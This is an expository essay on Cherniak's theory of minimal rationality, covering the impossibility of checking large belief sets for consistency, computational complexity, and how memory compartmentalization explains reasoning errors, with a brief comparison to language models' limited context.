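# Memory Compartmentalization and Minimal Rationality in Finite Agents

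## Finite agents and the idea of minimal rationality

Minimal rationality is a standard of reasoning for agents with limited time and memory. An agent meets it by making some, but not necessarily all, of the useful inferences from its beliefs, and by removing some, but not necessarily all, of the contradictions among them. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak developed the idea between 1981 and 1986 to oppose theories that took perfect reasoning as their model. He argued that an agent with a large memory cannot practically search all of it whenever it needs something, so it has to divide its memory into compartments, which are subsets whose items tend to be recalled together and separately from the rest. As a result, beliefs in different compartments can contradict each other without the agent noticing. A separate result, that no finite agent could check all its beliefs for consistency anyway,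 supports the argument.

A more basic question is how rational a creature has to be to have beliefs at all. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) approaches it through everyday predictions of behavior. In "A Scandal in Bohemia", Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden in a room. He has Watson throw in a smoke bomb and shout "fire", then watches the opponent run to the hiding place. The plan works because the opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and acts on that desire and belief. Holmes predicts this without knowing anything about the opponent's brain. Pedestrians risk their lives on similar reasoning about drivers whenever they step into a crosswalk.

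Cherniak treats everything an agent believes at a time as a set of sentences, its belief set, to specify how much reasoning such predictions assume. An inference adds a sentence to the set, whether or not the agent is conscious of making it. An explicit inconsistency is a pair such as p and not-p. A tacit inconsistency takes some reasoning to find, as with p, "if p then q" and not-q. For example, someone might believe that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that the dam will not break. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot. A set of beliefs is jointly consistent if they can all be true together, which requires more than each pair being compatible.

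Human beings have fixed limits on their cognitive capacities and available time. Cherniak calls this condition the finitary predicament. A Turing machine, the idealized computer of mathematical theory, has potentially infinite memory and computing time, but no actual reasoner does. Greater intelligence would not remove the limits. Even a creature with the resources of an entire galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe would be in the finitary predicament.

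### Three conditions and their ideal versions

Cherniak sets out three conditions that an agent must meet to have beliefs and desires. Each has an ideal counterpart, which philosophers had often assumed without saying so.

| Condition | Minimal version | Ideal version |
|---|---|---|
| General rationality | The agent attempts some of the apparently appropriate actions, though perhaps not all | The agent undertakes every apparently appropriate action |
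| Inference | The agent makes some of the sound and apparently useful inferences from its beliefs, though perhaps not all | The agent makes every such inference |
| Consistency | The agent would remove some of the inconsistencies that arose in its belief set, though perhaps not all | The agent would remove any inconsistency that arose |

An action is "apparently appropriate" if, according to the agent's own beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. The beliefs may be wrong. Cherniak treats the condition on actions as basic and derives the other two from it. Suppose someone who lives below a dam believes that it is raining and that rain will break the dam, and does not want to drown. If this person could never put the two beliefs together, they could never flee because of them, and an observer would have little reason to attribute the beliefs to them.

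An agent must choose which inferences to make as well as carry them out. If it spent its time deducing "p and p" from p, its reasoning would be sound but useless, so the minimal inference condition requires some sense of which conclusions are worth drawing. That sense cannot come entirely from reasoning, because the agent would then have to reason about which inference to make, and before that about how to choose, and so on without end. Cherniak concludes that mechanisms that involve no reasoning, some learned and some produced by natural selection, must do much of the choosing.

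All three conditions are necessary for belief, but Cherniak does not claim that they are sufficient. The agent must also refrain from enough of the actions that its beliefs and desires make inappropriate, because a creature that behaved at random would eventually do some things appropriate to any set of beliefs and desires.

The ideal inference condition is demanding, but it is weaker than the assumption in Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge and belief that a believer accepts every logical consequence of its beliefs, whether useful or not. There are infinitely many such consequences, and most are too long for anyone to state in a lifetime.

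### The argument by elimination

A theory of belief can require believers to have no rationality, perfect rationality, or something in between. People predict one another's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires, and Cherniak argues that only the middle option allows for this.

One possible theory of belief has no rationality requirement and counts a person as believing exactly the statements they would affirm. Such a person need not draw any inference, however obvious, and may hold any number of contradictory beliefs. An observer could use the theory to predict roughly what the person will affirm, but almost nothing else. All other actions would be equally likely, so none of them could count as evidence that the observer had attributed the wrong beliefs.

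Nobody meets the ideal requirement. Holmes's opponent is presumably forgetful and careless now and then, so under it he would have no beliefs for Holmes to exploit. A bigger problem is that a creature that met the requirement would find most of mathematics trivial. When Cherniak wrote, some people had wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms of number theory. They had not found out, but nobody concluded that they did not believe the axioms.

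Cherniak thinks it is too generous to defend economists' assumption of perfect choice by comparing it to the ideal gas laws in physics. When the best action depends on a difficult deduction, people may be no more likely to choose it than if they chose at random. In such cases, the ideal describes human beings roughly as well as phlogiston theory, the abandoned chemistry of combustion, describes real gases. Theorists overlook the gap between ideal and actual choices because they cannot work out the ideal answer either.

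That leaves the minimal condition, which Cherniak concludes people do use and ought to use. The argument is persuasive against the two extremes but establishes very little about the range between them, because "some but not necessarily all" fits both an agent that makes only a modest share of the useful inferences open to it and one that hardly ever misses any.

Contradictions get the same treatment. If an agent could hold unlimited inconsistencies, an observer who knew that it believed p could not expect it to act on p, since it might also believe something incompatible with p and act on that. A ban on explicit contradictions alone would not help, because tacit ones do the same damage. So some consistency is necessary. Against ideal consistency Cherniak has three objections:

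- People do not apply it. Nobody decides that a person has no beliefs on the strength of a single contradiction.
- An observer who did apply it would have to give up predicting any creature with roughly human logical ability. Only a creature that found much of mathematics trivial could meet the condition, unless it was extremely conservative about acquiring beliefs.
- It would make the believer irrational. A creature with human abilities and a normal wish to stay alive often has better uses for its time than maintaining perfect consistency.

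The objection about wasted effort matters most for Cherniak's later work on memory, because it implies that tolerating some contradictions is sensible, regardless of what observers require. It would hold even if a complete check were possible, though Cherniak later argued that it is not. Some of the surviving contradictions involve logical relations that are hard to see. Others come from what Cherniak was already calling compartmentalization, the tendency to recall different parts of the belief set in different types of situation, so that conflicting beliefs seldom come up together.

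### Dennett and Davidson

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson were Cherniak's main opponents, and both had serious reasons for a demanding standard of rationality. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett considered systems whose behaviour an observer can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them, from chess computers to mice. When a mouse sees a cat on the left and cheese on the right, an observer attributes to it the beliefs that there is a cat to the left and that, if there is a cat to the left, the mouse had better not go left. The observer can use these beliefs to predict what the mouse will do only if the mouse also concludes that it had better not go left. Dennett argued that, in general, an observer who does not assume that believers accept what follows from their beliefs cannot rule out that they will do something utterly stupid, and so cannot predict their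 behaviour at all.

Dennett did not think any actual creature is perfectly rational. Following a suggestion from John Vickers, he imagined that each system S has a set T of transformations that lead from beliefs to further beliefs. If T contained every valid transformation, S would believe every logical consequence of each of its beliefs. No actual system has a T that large, and a system with an empty T would not qualify as a believer.

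This argument is very close to Cherniak's elimination, which it preceded by ten years, but Dennett drew a different lesson from it. He asked what reason anyone could have for picking one set between the extremes and calling it the set for belief, whether "for earthlings, or for ten-year-old girls". He compared a permitted level of error to a new rule of chess under which a game with no more than k illegal moves is still legal. Weak players might average three unnoticed illegal moves per game, but they would still be playing ordinary chess and breaking its rules. To predict their actual blunders, an observer should stop talking about chess moves and study how these people tend to push pieces of wood around. Likewise, Dennett thought, an observer who wants to predict the actual behaviour of believers must stop talking about beliefs and look at how the system works.

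Cherniak saw a serious problem with requiring perfect rationality for belief. No attribution of a belief to a human being would ever be true, and beliefs would be at most useful myths.

In practice the two positions are closer than that suggests. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a method that starts from perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate. The subject only needs to be rational enough to reach the implications that bear on its current situation. This method will often yield the same predictions as Cherniak's account. Dennett and Cherniak still disagree about when a shortfall in rationality counts against having beliefs. In a passage that Cherniak quotes, Dennett had written that the grounds for attributing any beliefs at all weaken as apparent irrationality comes to light. Cherniak replies that failing to make an inference that would take until the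 heat death of the universe does not count against having beliefs at all, provided the agent makes enough of the easier ones.

Davidson's reasons come from the problem of interpreting other people. Cherniak quotes Davidson as requiring "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in anyone to whom we attribute beliefs, which sounds like a minimal condition. But Davidson also doubted that anything could clearly convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a at the same time. Cherniak takes this as an ideal condition on preferences and considers it false, because inconsistent preferences are often the best explanation of what people say and do.

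The criticism fits that passage better than it fits Davidson's view as a whole, which does not demand perfect consistency. In a 1982 essay included in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) argues that an interpreter faces too many unknowns to work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch, and must begin by assuming that the person is largely consistent and largely right. The consistency required is "a matter of degree". Small lapses against a background of agreement cause no difficulty, but large ones undermine the interpreter's ability to describe the person as having thoughts at all. Davidson even proposes that a mind can hold conflicting beliefs because it has partly independent, overlapping divisions.

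### What sets the standard for a given agent

Cherniak's answer to Dennett's question is that the psychology of the particular subject determines the standard. He relies mainly on two theories. The first, a theory of feasible inferences, ranks inferences by how hard they are for a given kind of reasoner. Most people can easily infer "if not-q then not-p" from "if p then q". They have more trouble inferring "if everything is F, then everything is G" from "there is something such that, if it is F, then everything is G", although that inference is equally valid. The second, a theory of memory, bears on which beliefs a person is likely to have in mind together.

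Ordinary observers have a rough theory of feasible inferences. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) illustrates this with two cases. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognized as a sign of trouble. He let the operation continue, and there was an explosion. It took another six months for a Cambridge professor to prove the theorem needed to derive the equation from the data. Oscar has an excellent excuse, and nobody doubts that he believed the data. Otto's job was to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. Suppose he says that he had memorized the plan, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. People would start to look for a hidden motive or a missing belief. Neither man drew the conclusion that his information supported, but people judge them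 differently because Otto's inference was easier.

The ranking of inferences by difficulty may differ between agents. *Minimal Rationality* leaves open whether some inferences are so obvious that any believer must be able to make them. In *Feasible Inferences*, Cherniak (1981) argues that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but that no particular one is required. Very little about agents in general follows from what is true of a typical human, so a different kind of reasoner would need its own theory of which inferences are easy.

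This does not answer the chess comparison, since facts about which mistakes people make do not turn those mistakes into legal moves. Cherniak responds by separating a norm from the minimal conditions. People ought to make all the sound inferences that are both feasible for them and useful by their own lights. They regularly fall short of this through forgetfulness, and are then open to criticism, but they remain believers. The norm is well below the ideal, because most of the sound inferences a person could make are of no use, and trying to make them all could waste a lifetime. So Dennett is right that average performance does not define correct performance, but it does not follow that correct performance must be perfect.

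Vagueness is harder to eliminate. Cherniak accepts that the minimal conditions have no sharp boundary, and defends this on the ground that the observer is finite too. A rough judgment that an antique chair is fragile may be all that anyone has time for before somebody sits on it. Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, objects that accounts that treat beliefs as sentences can draw the line between direct and remote consequences in many places and offer no guidance about which to choose. Another problem is that if a believer must accept every direct consequence of its beliefs, and then every direct consequence of those, a long chain of small steps can bring back the requirement of ideal rationality. Cherniak's version avoids this because it requires only some inferences and because even easy steps together take a lot of time and effort, but it depends on leaving the boundary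 vague.

So far the dispute has been about the upper limit on the rationality that belief requires. Stephen Stich, who agrees with Cherniak in rejecting idealized standards, has expressed a mild doubt about the lower limit. He questions whether attributing beliefs to a creature with no minimal reasoning ability would really be useless for prediction. Stich's own account of belief gives one way to explain a lower limit without appealing to prediction. On this account, to say that someone believes p is to say that the person is in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to assert p sincerely. The similarity depends partly on the inferences that the state enters into, so attribution starts to fail when a subject's inferences are very unlike the observer's own. Familiar mistakes, such as a boy at a lemonade stand giving the wrong change, cause no trouble, because observers know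 that they make such mistakes themselves. The lower limit therefore depends on who is attributing the belief, which makes it less objective than Cherniak wants. The argument about memory needs only the upper limit, the claim that an agent can miss inferences and hold contradictions and still have beliefs.

The finitary predicament is not specific to brains. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, also works within fixed limits. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its lasting knowledge is in its weights, the numbers set during training. A forward pass is one run through the network's layers, and it produces one new token. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once. Many models also produce written reasoning, intermediate steps that they write out as tokens before they answer.

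## Why no finite agent can check all its beliefs for consistency

To meet the ideal consistency condition, an agent would have to be able to find every contradiction among its beliefs. The most straightforward way to look for them is with a truth table, which lists every possible combination of truth and falsehood for the basic propositions behind the beliefs. The agent searches the list for a combination that makes all its beliefs true. If there is one, the beliefs are jointly consistent; otherwise, they are not. This method always gives the right answer, but the list can be very long.

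Suppose someone who lives below a dam believes three things: if it is raining, the dam will break; if the dam breaks, the valley will flood; and it is raining and the valley will not flood. These beliefs involve three basic propositions, about the rain, the dam and the valley. Each can be true or false, so the truth table has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. An "if" statement counts as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

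| Raining | Dam breaks | Valley floods | If rain, dam breaks | If dam breaks, valley floods | Rain and no flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | false |
| true | true | false | true | false | true |
| true | false | true | false | true | false |
| true | false | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | true | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | false | false |
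| false | false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | true | true | false |

No row has "true" in all three of the right-hand columns, so the beliefs are inconsistent. The agent has to check every row to establish this. If it had found a row with "true" in all three columns, it could have stopped there and concluded that the beliefs were consistent.

A fourth proposition, such as "the road is closed", doubles the table because it could be true or false in each of the eight existing rows. Each further proposition doubles it again, so ten propositions need 1,024 rows, twenty need more than a million, and n need 2ⁿ.

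### The 138 propositions

An example in Cherniak's 1986 book *Minimal Rationality* shows how soon checking beliefs for consistency with a truth table becomes hopeless. In his 1988 article *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak sets out the arithmetic for a computer that checks each row of the table in the time light takes to cross a proton and has been running since the big bang, which he puts at twenty billion years ago.

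A proton is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across and light travels at about 3 × 10⁸ metres per second, so each row takes about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds. The computer therefore has time for about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows. A table for 137 propositions has 1.7 × 10⁴¹ rows, which it could just finish. A table for 138 has 3.5 × 10⁴¹, which it could not. (The article gives the crossing time as 2.9 × 10⁻²³ seconds, almost nine times too long, but the total relies on roughly the right number of rows per second, so the slip makes no difference.)

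Different assumptions hardly change the limit. Astronomers now put the age of the universe at about 13.8 billion years, which lowers the limit by one proposition. A computer a million times faster could check only about twenty more.

People seem to store far more than 138 items. Cherniak's estimate for an adult is 2.3 million, made up of 100,000 words and concepts, 100,000 general facts, 100,000 goals and two million memories of events. The figure for events assumes that a person learns something new every waking minute for seventy years and forgets nine tenths of it. Many of these items are not beliefs, and Cherniak offers the total only as a crude guide, but even a hundredth of it would be far more than 138.

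The 138 items are basic propositions, though, not beliefs. Cherniak specifies that they are logically independent, so they could be true or false in any combination. If an agent's beliefs were independent in this sense, they could all be true together, and their consistency would not need checking. The difficulty comes from beliefs that connect basic propositions, like the two conditionals about the dam.

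The difficulty of the check also depends on how much the agent leaves undecided. Someone who believes that it is raining and that the valley will not flood has already ruled out six of the eight rows above and only needs to check the other two. An agent with a definite opinion on each of the 138 propositions would have a single row to check. The example therefore applies to agents that leave many basic propositions undecided while holding beliefs about how they are connected. People often do this, as when they believe that their keys are either in the coat or on the desk but have no belief about which. The number of stored items does not by itself measure how hard the check is.

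### Pairs and rows

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* misreports the example. It says Cherniak pointed out that someone with 140 logically independent beliefs would have approximately 1.4 tredecillion pairs of beliefs to check. That 43-digit number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of rows in a truth table for 140 propositions. The number of pairs is 140 × 139 ÷ 2, or 9,730, which a person could check in about 27 hours at ten seconds a pair.

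The mistake matters because checking pairs of beliefs is much easier than checking joint consistency but misses contradictions like the one in the table above, where any two of the three beliefs can be true together.

Checking larger groups of beliefs can still miss an inconsistency. Suppose a host believes that one of twenty guests took a ring, but also believes of each guest that this person did not take it. These 21 beliefs cannot all be true, but any twenty of them could be. The host could therefore check every group of up to twenty beliefs without finding an inconsistency.

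The number of pairs also grows much more slowly than the number of rows:

| Propositions | Pairs | Rows | Time for Cherniak's computer to check the rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | far less than a billionth of a second |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4 billionths of a second |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 49 days |
| 137 | 9,316 | 1.7 × 10⁴¹ | 18 billion years |
| 138 | 9,453 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 37 billion years |
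| 140 | 9,730 | 1.4 × 10⁴² | 147 billion years |

With 2.3 million beliefs, there would be about 2.6 trillion pairs. A person checking one pair per second would need 84,000 years, so the encyclopedia is right that nobody could compare all their beliefs in pairs. An ordinary computer checking a billion pairs per second would finish in 44 minutes, but no similar increase in speed would make the truth-table method feasible.

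### Whether a better method exists

A problem may be easy even if one method of solving it is slow. For example, someone could check whether two numbers have a common factor by trying every possible factor, but this is impractical if the numbers have hundreds of digits. Euclid's algorithm answers the same question by repeated division and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, never takes more than about five divisions per digit. Perhaps there is a similar shortcut for checking consistency.

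Computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve problems grow with their size, gives strong but incomplete evidence that no efficient method can check every set of beliefs for consistency. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that theorists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The class P contains the problems that some efficient method can solve. The class NP contains the problems for which an efficient method can recognize a correct solution, even if finding one is hard. Sudoku is an example, since a finished grid is easy to check. Similarly, an agent given a row of a truth table that makes all its beliefs true can quickly confirm that it does, but finding that row among all the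 others is hard.

Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that this problem, called satisfiability or SAT, is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. An efficient method for checking the consistency of any set of beliefs would therefore also let us efficiently decide whether a salesman can visit a list of cities within a given distance, and solve hundreds of other problems for which people have looked for an efficient method without success.

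This makes consistency intractable only if P and NP are different. Almost all complexity theorists assume that they are, but the question was still open in early December 2026. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result does not provide a technique for settling P versus NP.

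Theorists had also worked with a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It held that any method for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of propositions. 3-SAT is a restricted version of SAT in which each statement joins three basic propositions or their negations with "or". OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the hypothesis in October 2026. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (*Computational Complexity*, 2026) gives a bound for OpenAI's method that grows more slowly than an exponential, though still faster than any polynomial. So it is no longer safe to assume that a consistency check must take exponential time in the worst case.

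OpenAI's method makes no difference to actual agents. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method still tries every combination of truth values on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ propositions and clauses, far more than any computer could store, so with 138 propositions it would do no better than the truth table.

Theorems about how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem do not settle what a particular agent can check. Aaronson points out that an exponential method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than a polynomial one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. So a proof that P and NP differ would not show that a person's actual beliefs are impossible to check, and a proof that they are equal might yield a method too slow to use.

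One suitable row is enough to show that a set of beliefs is consistent, but showing that it is inconsistent requires a proof that no such row exists. Theorists suspect that no system of logical proof has short proofs for every inconsistent set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some logical truths with fewer than 100 basic propositions probably have only astronomically long proofs in the usual systems. An agent that believed the negation of one of these truths would be contradicting itself and might have no practical way to discover this using those systems.

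### Intractable and undecidable problems

A problem is undecidable if no procedure gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Consistency in the truth-table sense is decidable, because the table has finitely many rows and the agent could eventually check them all. But it is intractable if P and NP differ. Aaronson gives another example of the distinction, from a letter that Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. To find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols, a computer could try every string up to that length. It would eventually get an answer, but only long after the universe had decayed into black holes and radiation.

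Truth tables cannot show that "every dam leaks" contradicts "this dam does not leak", because they ignore the internal structure of propositions. Detecting such contradictions requires first-order logic, which deals with words such as "every" and "some". Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that first-order logic is undecidable, so no procedure can determine in every case whether a sentence follows from given premises or whether a set of sentences is consistent.

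In the 1988 article, Cherniak observes that the usual model of a perfectly rational agent requires this ability, which no computer could have even with unlimited memory and time. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of the point.

Church's theorem rules out a general procedure for checking consistency, but many particular cases are still easy, including the one about leaking dams. The theorem also applies to every computer, however large, so it isn't specific to agents with limited time and memory. The example of the 138 propositions is more relevant to finite agents, because an agent with enough time could solve it.

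### Easier cases

NP-completeness concerns the hardest sets of beliefs of a given size, and an agent's actual beliefs may be much easier to check. Engineers routinely check chip and software designs with programs called SAT solvers, which often handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of propositions, and sometimes millions. A typical solver provisionally makes one proposition true or false and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of choices responsible so that it can skip every other row of the truth table that shares it.

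This is a serious objection to using the truth table as a measure of difficulty. An agent with 138 undecided propositions might well be able to check its beliefs in a fraction of a second. Cherniak's point still holds in a weaker form, since no known method is fast for every belief set, and even ordinary-looking beliefs can be hard to check. Suppose a hotel clerk believes that each of thirteen guests has one of the hotel's twelve rooms and that no two guests share. The clerk can find the contradiction by counting. Expressing these beliefs with one basic proposition for each pairing of guest and room takes 13 × 12 = 156 propositions. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, a rule of inference behind many automated provers, can prove this kind of contradiction only with proofs whose length grows exponentially with the number of rooms. Samuel Buss showed two years later that some other proof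 systems need proofs of only polynomial length. A contradiction can therefore be very hard to find with one method and easy with another, much as Cherniak held that the difficulty of an inference depends on who is making it.

Checking also takes far fewer steps when few of the beliefs are connected. Suppose that 138 propositions fall into 14 groups of at most ten, and that no belief involves propositions from more than one group. The whole set of beliefs is then consistent if the beliefs within each group are consistent, so the agent can check the groups separately. It needs at most 14 × 1,024 = 14,336 truth-table rows instead of 3.5 × 10⁴¹. At one row a second, a person could finish in about four hours.

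The groups can share some propositions. Suppose 17 groups of ten form a chain, each sharing two propositions with the next, which again makes 138 propositions in all. The agent goes through the 1,024 rows of the first group and notes which of the four combinations of truth values for the two shared propositions appear in a consistent row. In the second group, it considers only rows that match one of those combinations, notes which combinations the next two shared propositions can take, and continues down the chain. If any consistent row remains in the last group, the whole set is consistent. The agent examines at most 17,408 rows and misses no contradictions.

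Computer scientists use a quantity called treewidth to measure how widely this approach applies. To calculate it, they arrange the propositions in overlapping groups that form a tree, with a chain as the simplest case. All the propositions in a belief must appear together in at least one group, and the groups that contain a given proposition must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. In the chain it is at most nine. The number of rows roughly doubles with each increase of one in treewidth, but for a fixed treewidth it grows only in proportion to the number of propositions. Finding the best arrangement is a hard problem, but a reasonably good arrangement is often enough.

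Eyal Amir and Sheila McIlraith developed a related method, which they call partition-based reasoning, for large collections of logical statements. It divides the statements into linked parts, draws conclusions within each part, and passes to neighboring parts only the conclusions stated in their shared vocabulary.

Whether an agent can feasibly check all its beliefs depends heavily on how they are connected. Cherniak expects the human mind to be holistically structured, which would make small, nearly separate groups of beliefs unlikely. The 1988 article mentions the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that common sense does not typically divide into self-contained areas. A belief about the weather, for example, can bear on beliefs about roads, insurance, crops and a relative's mood. But treewidth depends on more than the range of topics a belief can affect, and neither Cherniak nor Dreyfus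 measures it. It is plausible that human beliefs are too interconnected to check, but the 138 propositions do not establish this.

### What follows for finite agents

No known method guarantees that an agent with a large and richly connected belief set will find every contradiction in the time available. An agent with only ten basic propositions can check its beliefs with pencil and paper, so the claim that no finite agent can check all its beliefs is too strong if taken literally. The weaker claim is defensible, and it is enough for Cherniak's case against requiring believers to be ideally consistent.

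A finite agent's beliefs can still be consistent. If they were all true, they would be consistent without any checking. The agent could also choose one row of the table as its complete picture of the world and accept only beliefs that are true in that row. Each check would be quick, and the accepted beliefs could not contradict each other. But if the dam broke in that row and the agent then saw that the dam had held, it would have to reject what it saw or search for a new row that fitted everything else it believed, which is the original problem. Keeping the original row would be an example of the extreme conservatism about new beliefs that Cherniak allowed as an exception.

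Consistency may still be a worthwhile aim despite this result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people should try to approximate an ideal they cannot reach, so a reflective adult who checks more beliefs than a young child is more rational. Cherniak can accept that more checking is sometimes better, as long as the agent has no better use for its time. He thinks quick but fallible methods can be the rational choice when reliable ones would take too long.

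None of this yet gives an agent a reason to divide its memory into compartments. Cherniak's imaginary computer has every proposition available at once, without searching, and still can't check all its beliefs for consistency. An agent with an undivided memory would have the same problem, and it could respond by checking beliefs at random or by comparing each new belief with a few old ones. It might then miss some contradictions, but there would be no reason for these to be between beliefs in different compartments. In partition-based reasoning, dividing the beliefs even makes contradictions easier to find, because the parts exchange everything relevant. Cherniak's case for compartments, in which separated beliefs often aren't compared, depends on the effort of searching memory.

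## Active memory, stored memory and obvious mistakes

A person can think about only a few beliefs at a time. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) incorporates this everyday observation into a two-part model of memory that was standard in psychology at the time. Active memory, which Cherniak also calls short-term memory, contains whatever the person is thinking about. Long-term memory contains everything else they remember, including almost all their beliefs.

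Active memory has room for about six chunks, or meaningful units such as randomly chosen words. A chunk stays there for less than half a minute unless the person keeps repeating it. All reasoning happens in active memory, so a person can draw a conclusion from two beliefs, or notice that they conflict, only while both are there. The person need not be conscious of these beliefs. For example, someone who drives safely while absorbed in conversation is using beliefs about the road. Cherniak also allows that people may have several active memories for different purposes, such as understanding speech.

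Long-term memory has no practical size limit and can keep some items indefinitely, but its contents are nearly inert. They do not combine with each other, and they affect behavior only after the person recalls them. Recalling an item copies it into active memory and leaves the original in place. The person searches only part of the store to find it, because the whole store is too large to search.

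Some psychologists, following Frederic Bartlett, held that people merge new information in long-term memory with what they already know, and later reconstruct events from fragments. Cherniak accepts that stored beliefs may change in this way but argues that they undergo much less processing than beliefs in active memory.

### Quine's web of belief

Cherniak thinks philosophers had taken a very different model for granted. The main example is W. V. Quine's picture of knowledge, often called the web of belief. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", Quine compared all of science to a field of force that meets experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with a belief near the edge, beliefs further in have to change too, because the beliefs are logically connected.

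Suppose a villager who believes that the local dam is sound sees it crack. In Quine's picture, the villager's beliefs about the safety of the valley, the value of the houses and the competence of the engineers all change to fit, while in Cherniak's each belief changes only if the villager thinks of it. For Quine's picture to be accurate, active memory would have to hold all of long-term memory at once. In a slightly more realistic version, a small active memory would always receive exactly the beliefs it needed, but the villager would still need at least the ability to search all of long-term memory.

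Quine may have meant only that people ought to revise their beliefs in this way. If so, forgetful people are not a counterexample. Cherniak rejects this reading because Quine wanted the theory of knowledge to be part of natural science. Quine also explained the connections between sentences by conditioned response in *Word and Object*, which makes sense only as an account of what people actually do. But Cherniak admits that Quine does not always separate how people revise their beliefs from how they ought to. The criticism is therefore strongest against anyone who uses the web of belief to predict or explain behavior.

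### What later memory research changed

Nelson Cowan has since lowered George Miller's 1956 estimate of this capacity from seven chunks, plus or minus two, to four, plus or minus one, according to Finley (2025) in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

They have also questioned whether reasoning happens in the small store they were measuring. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) describes how Baddeley and Hitch tested this in the 1970s by loading people's short-term memory with irrelevant information and then giving them verbal reasoning, reading comprehension and list-learning tasks. A full load caused moderate interference, and a light one caused little or none. Other researchers had already described a patient with a severely reduced memory span but no obvious general impairment in thinking. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the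 short-term store is only one component of a larger system, working memory, which also includes a "central executive" that controls attention.

The number of words someone can repeat back does not measure how many beliefs they can reason with. Still, Hitch and colleagues put the practical capacity of visual working memory at a few items, and leave open whether it consists of a fixed number of slots or a divisible resource. People can remember more when items are grouped. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026), people recalled organized sets of up to 12 items more efficiently than expected for ungrouped lists of that length. The proposed explanation is that attention holds only a few pointers, each of which can retrieve a larger group from memory.

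Researchers disagree about whether working memory and long-term memory are separate stores. On Cowan's theory, working memory is mostly the part of long-term memory that is currently activated. Finley reports that evidence from brain anatomy and behavior challenges this view. *Attentional Refreshing in the Absence of Long-Term Memory Content* (2023) also supports separate stores. It found that distracting mental work affected memory for real words and made-up words equally, although made-up words have no entry in long-term memory. This suggests that people can keep items available by returning their attention to them, without help from long-term memory.

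Cherniak's argument does not depend on whether recalling a belief means copying it or, as Cowan holds, activating it where it is, because a person can use only a few beliefs together either way. The claim that stored items are inert is harder to defend. Finley describes implicit memory, in which past experience changes what people do without their awareness, as with skills. Cherniak could say that this information passes through an unconscious active memory, but the six-chunk limit might not apply there. The model works best for beliefs that a person has to bring together deliberately, which are the kind involved in the following mistakes.

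### Three mistakes

In Cherniak's first case, a man called Jones proves at one stage of a long derivation that a = b and at another that b = c. He would agree with either equation if asked, yet he wonders whether a = c and cannot find out. Cherniak's explanation is that Jones was not thinking of both equations when he asked himself the question. Neither forgetting nor difficulty explains the failure, since Jones still believes both equations and the inference is about as easy as inferences get. Cherniak's explanation requires a distinction between active and long-term memory but no assumption about how long-term memory is arranged, and the two equations even belong to the same proof.

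In the second case, Smith lights a match to see whether a gasoline tank is empty. He believes that a flame can ignite gasoline, and he uses matches to light bonfires. He also believes that this match has a flame, since he would not touch the tip. He does not want to die. Cherniak suggests that Smith has filed the belief about gasoline under something like "means of ignition" and the belief about the match under "means of illumination". Because he needed light, he checked only the second category.

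Here the arrangement of memory helps explain which belief Smith failed to recall. It also suggests when he would have recalled it, for example if he had been looking for a way to start a fire. However, Cherniak infers Smith's categories largely from the mistake they are supposed to explain. To test the explanation properly, an observer would need to know what Smith recalls in other situations. Cherniak compares the case to Karl Duncker's experiments on problem-solving, in which people often failed to see that a box full of tacks could serve as a shelf for a candle.

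The third case comes from the history of medicine. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that molds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means the bacteria are not growing there. But they did not consider that molds might release something that acts against bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had stored the first fact as practical laboratory lore about contamination and the second as microbiological theory.

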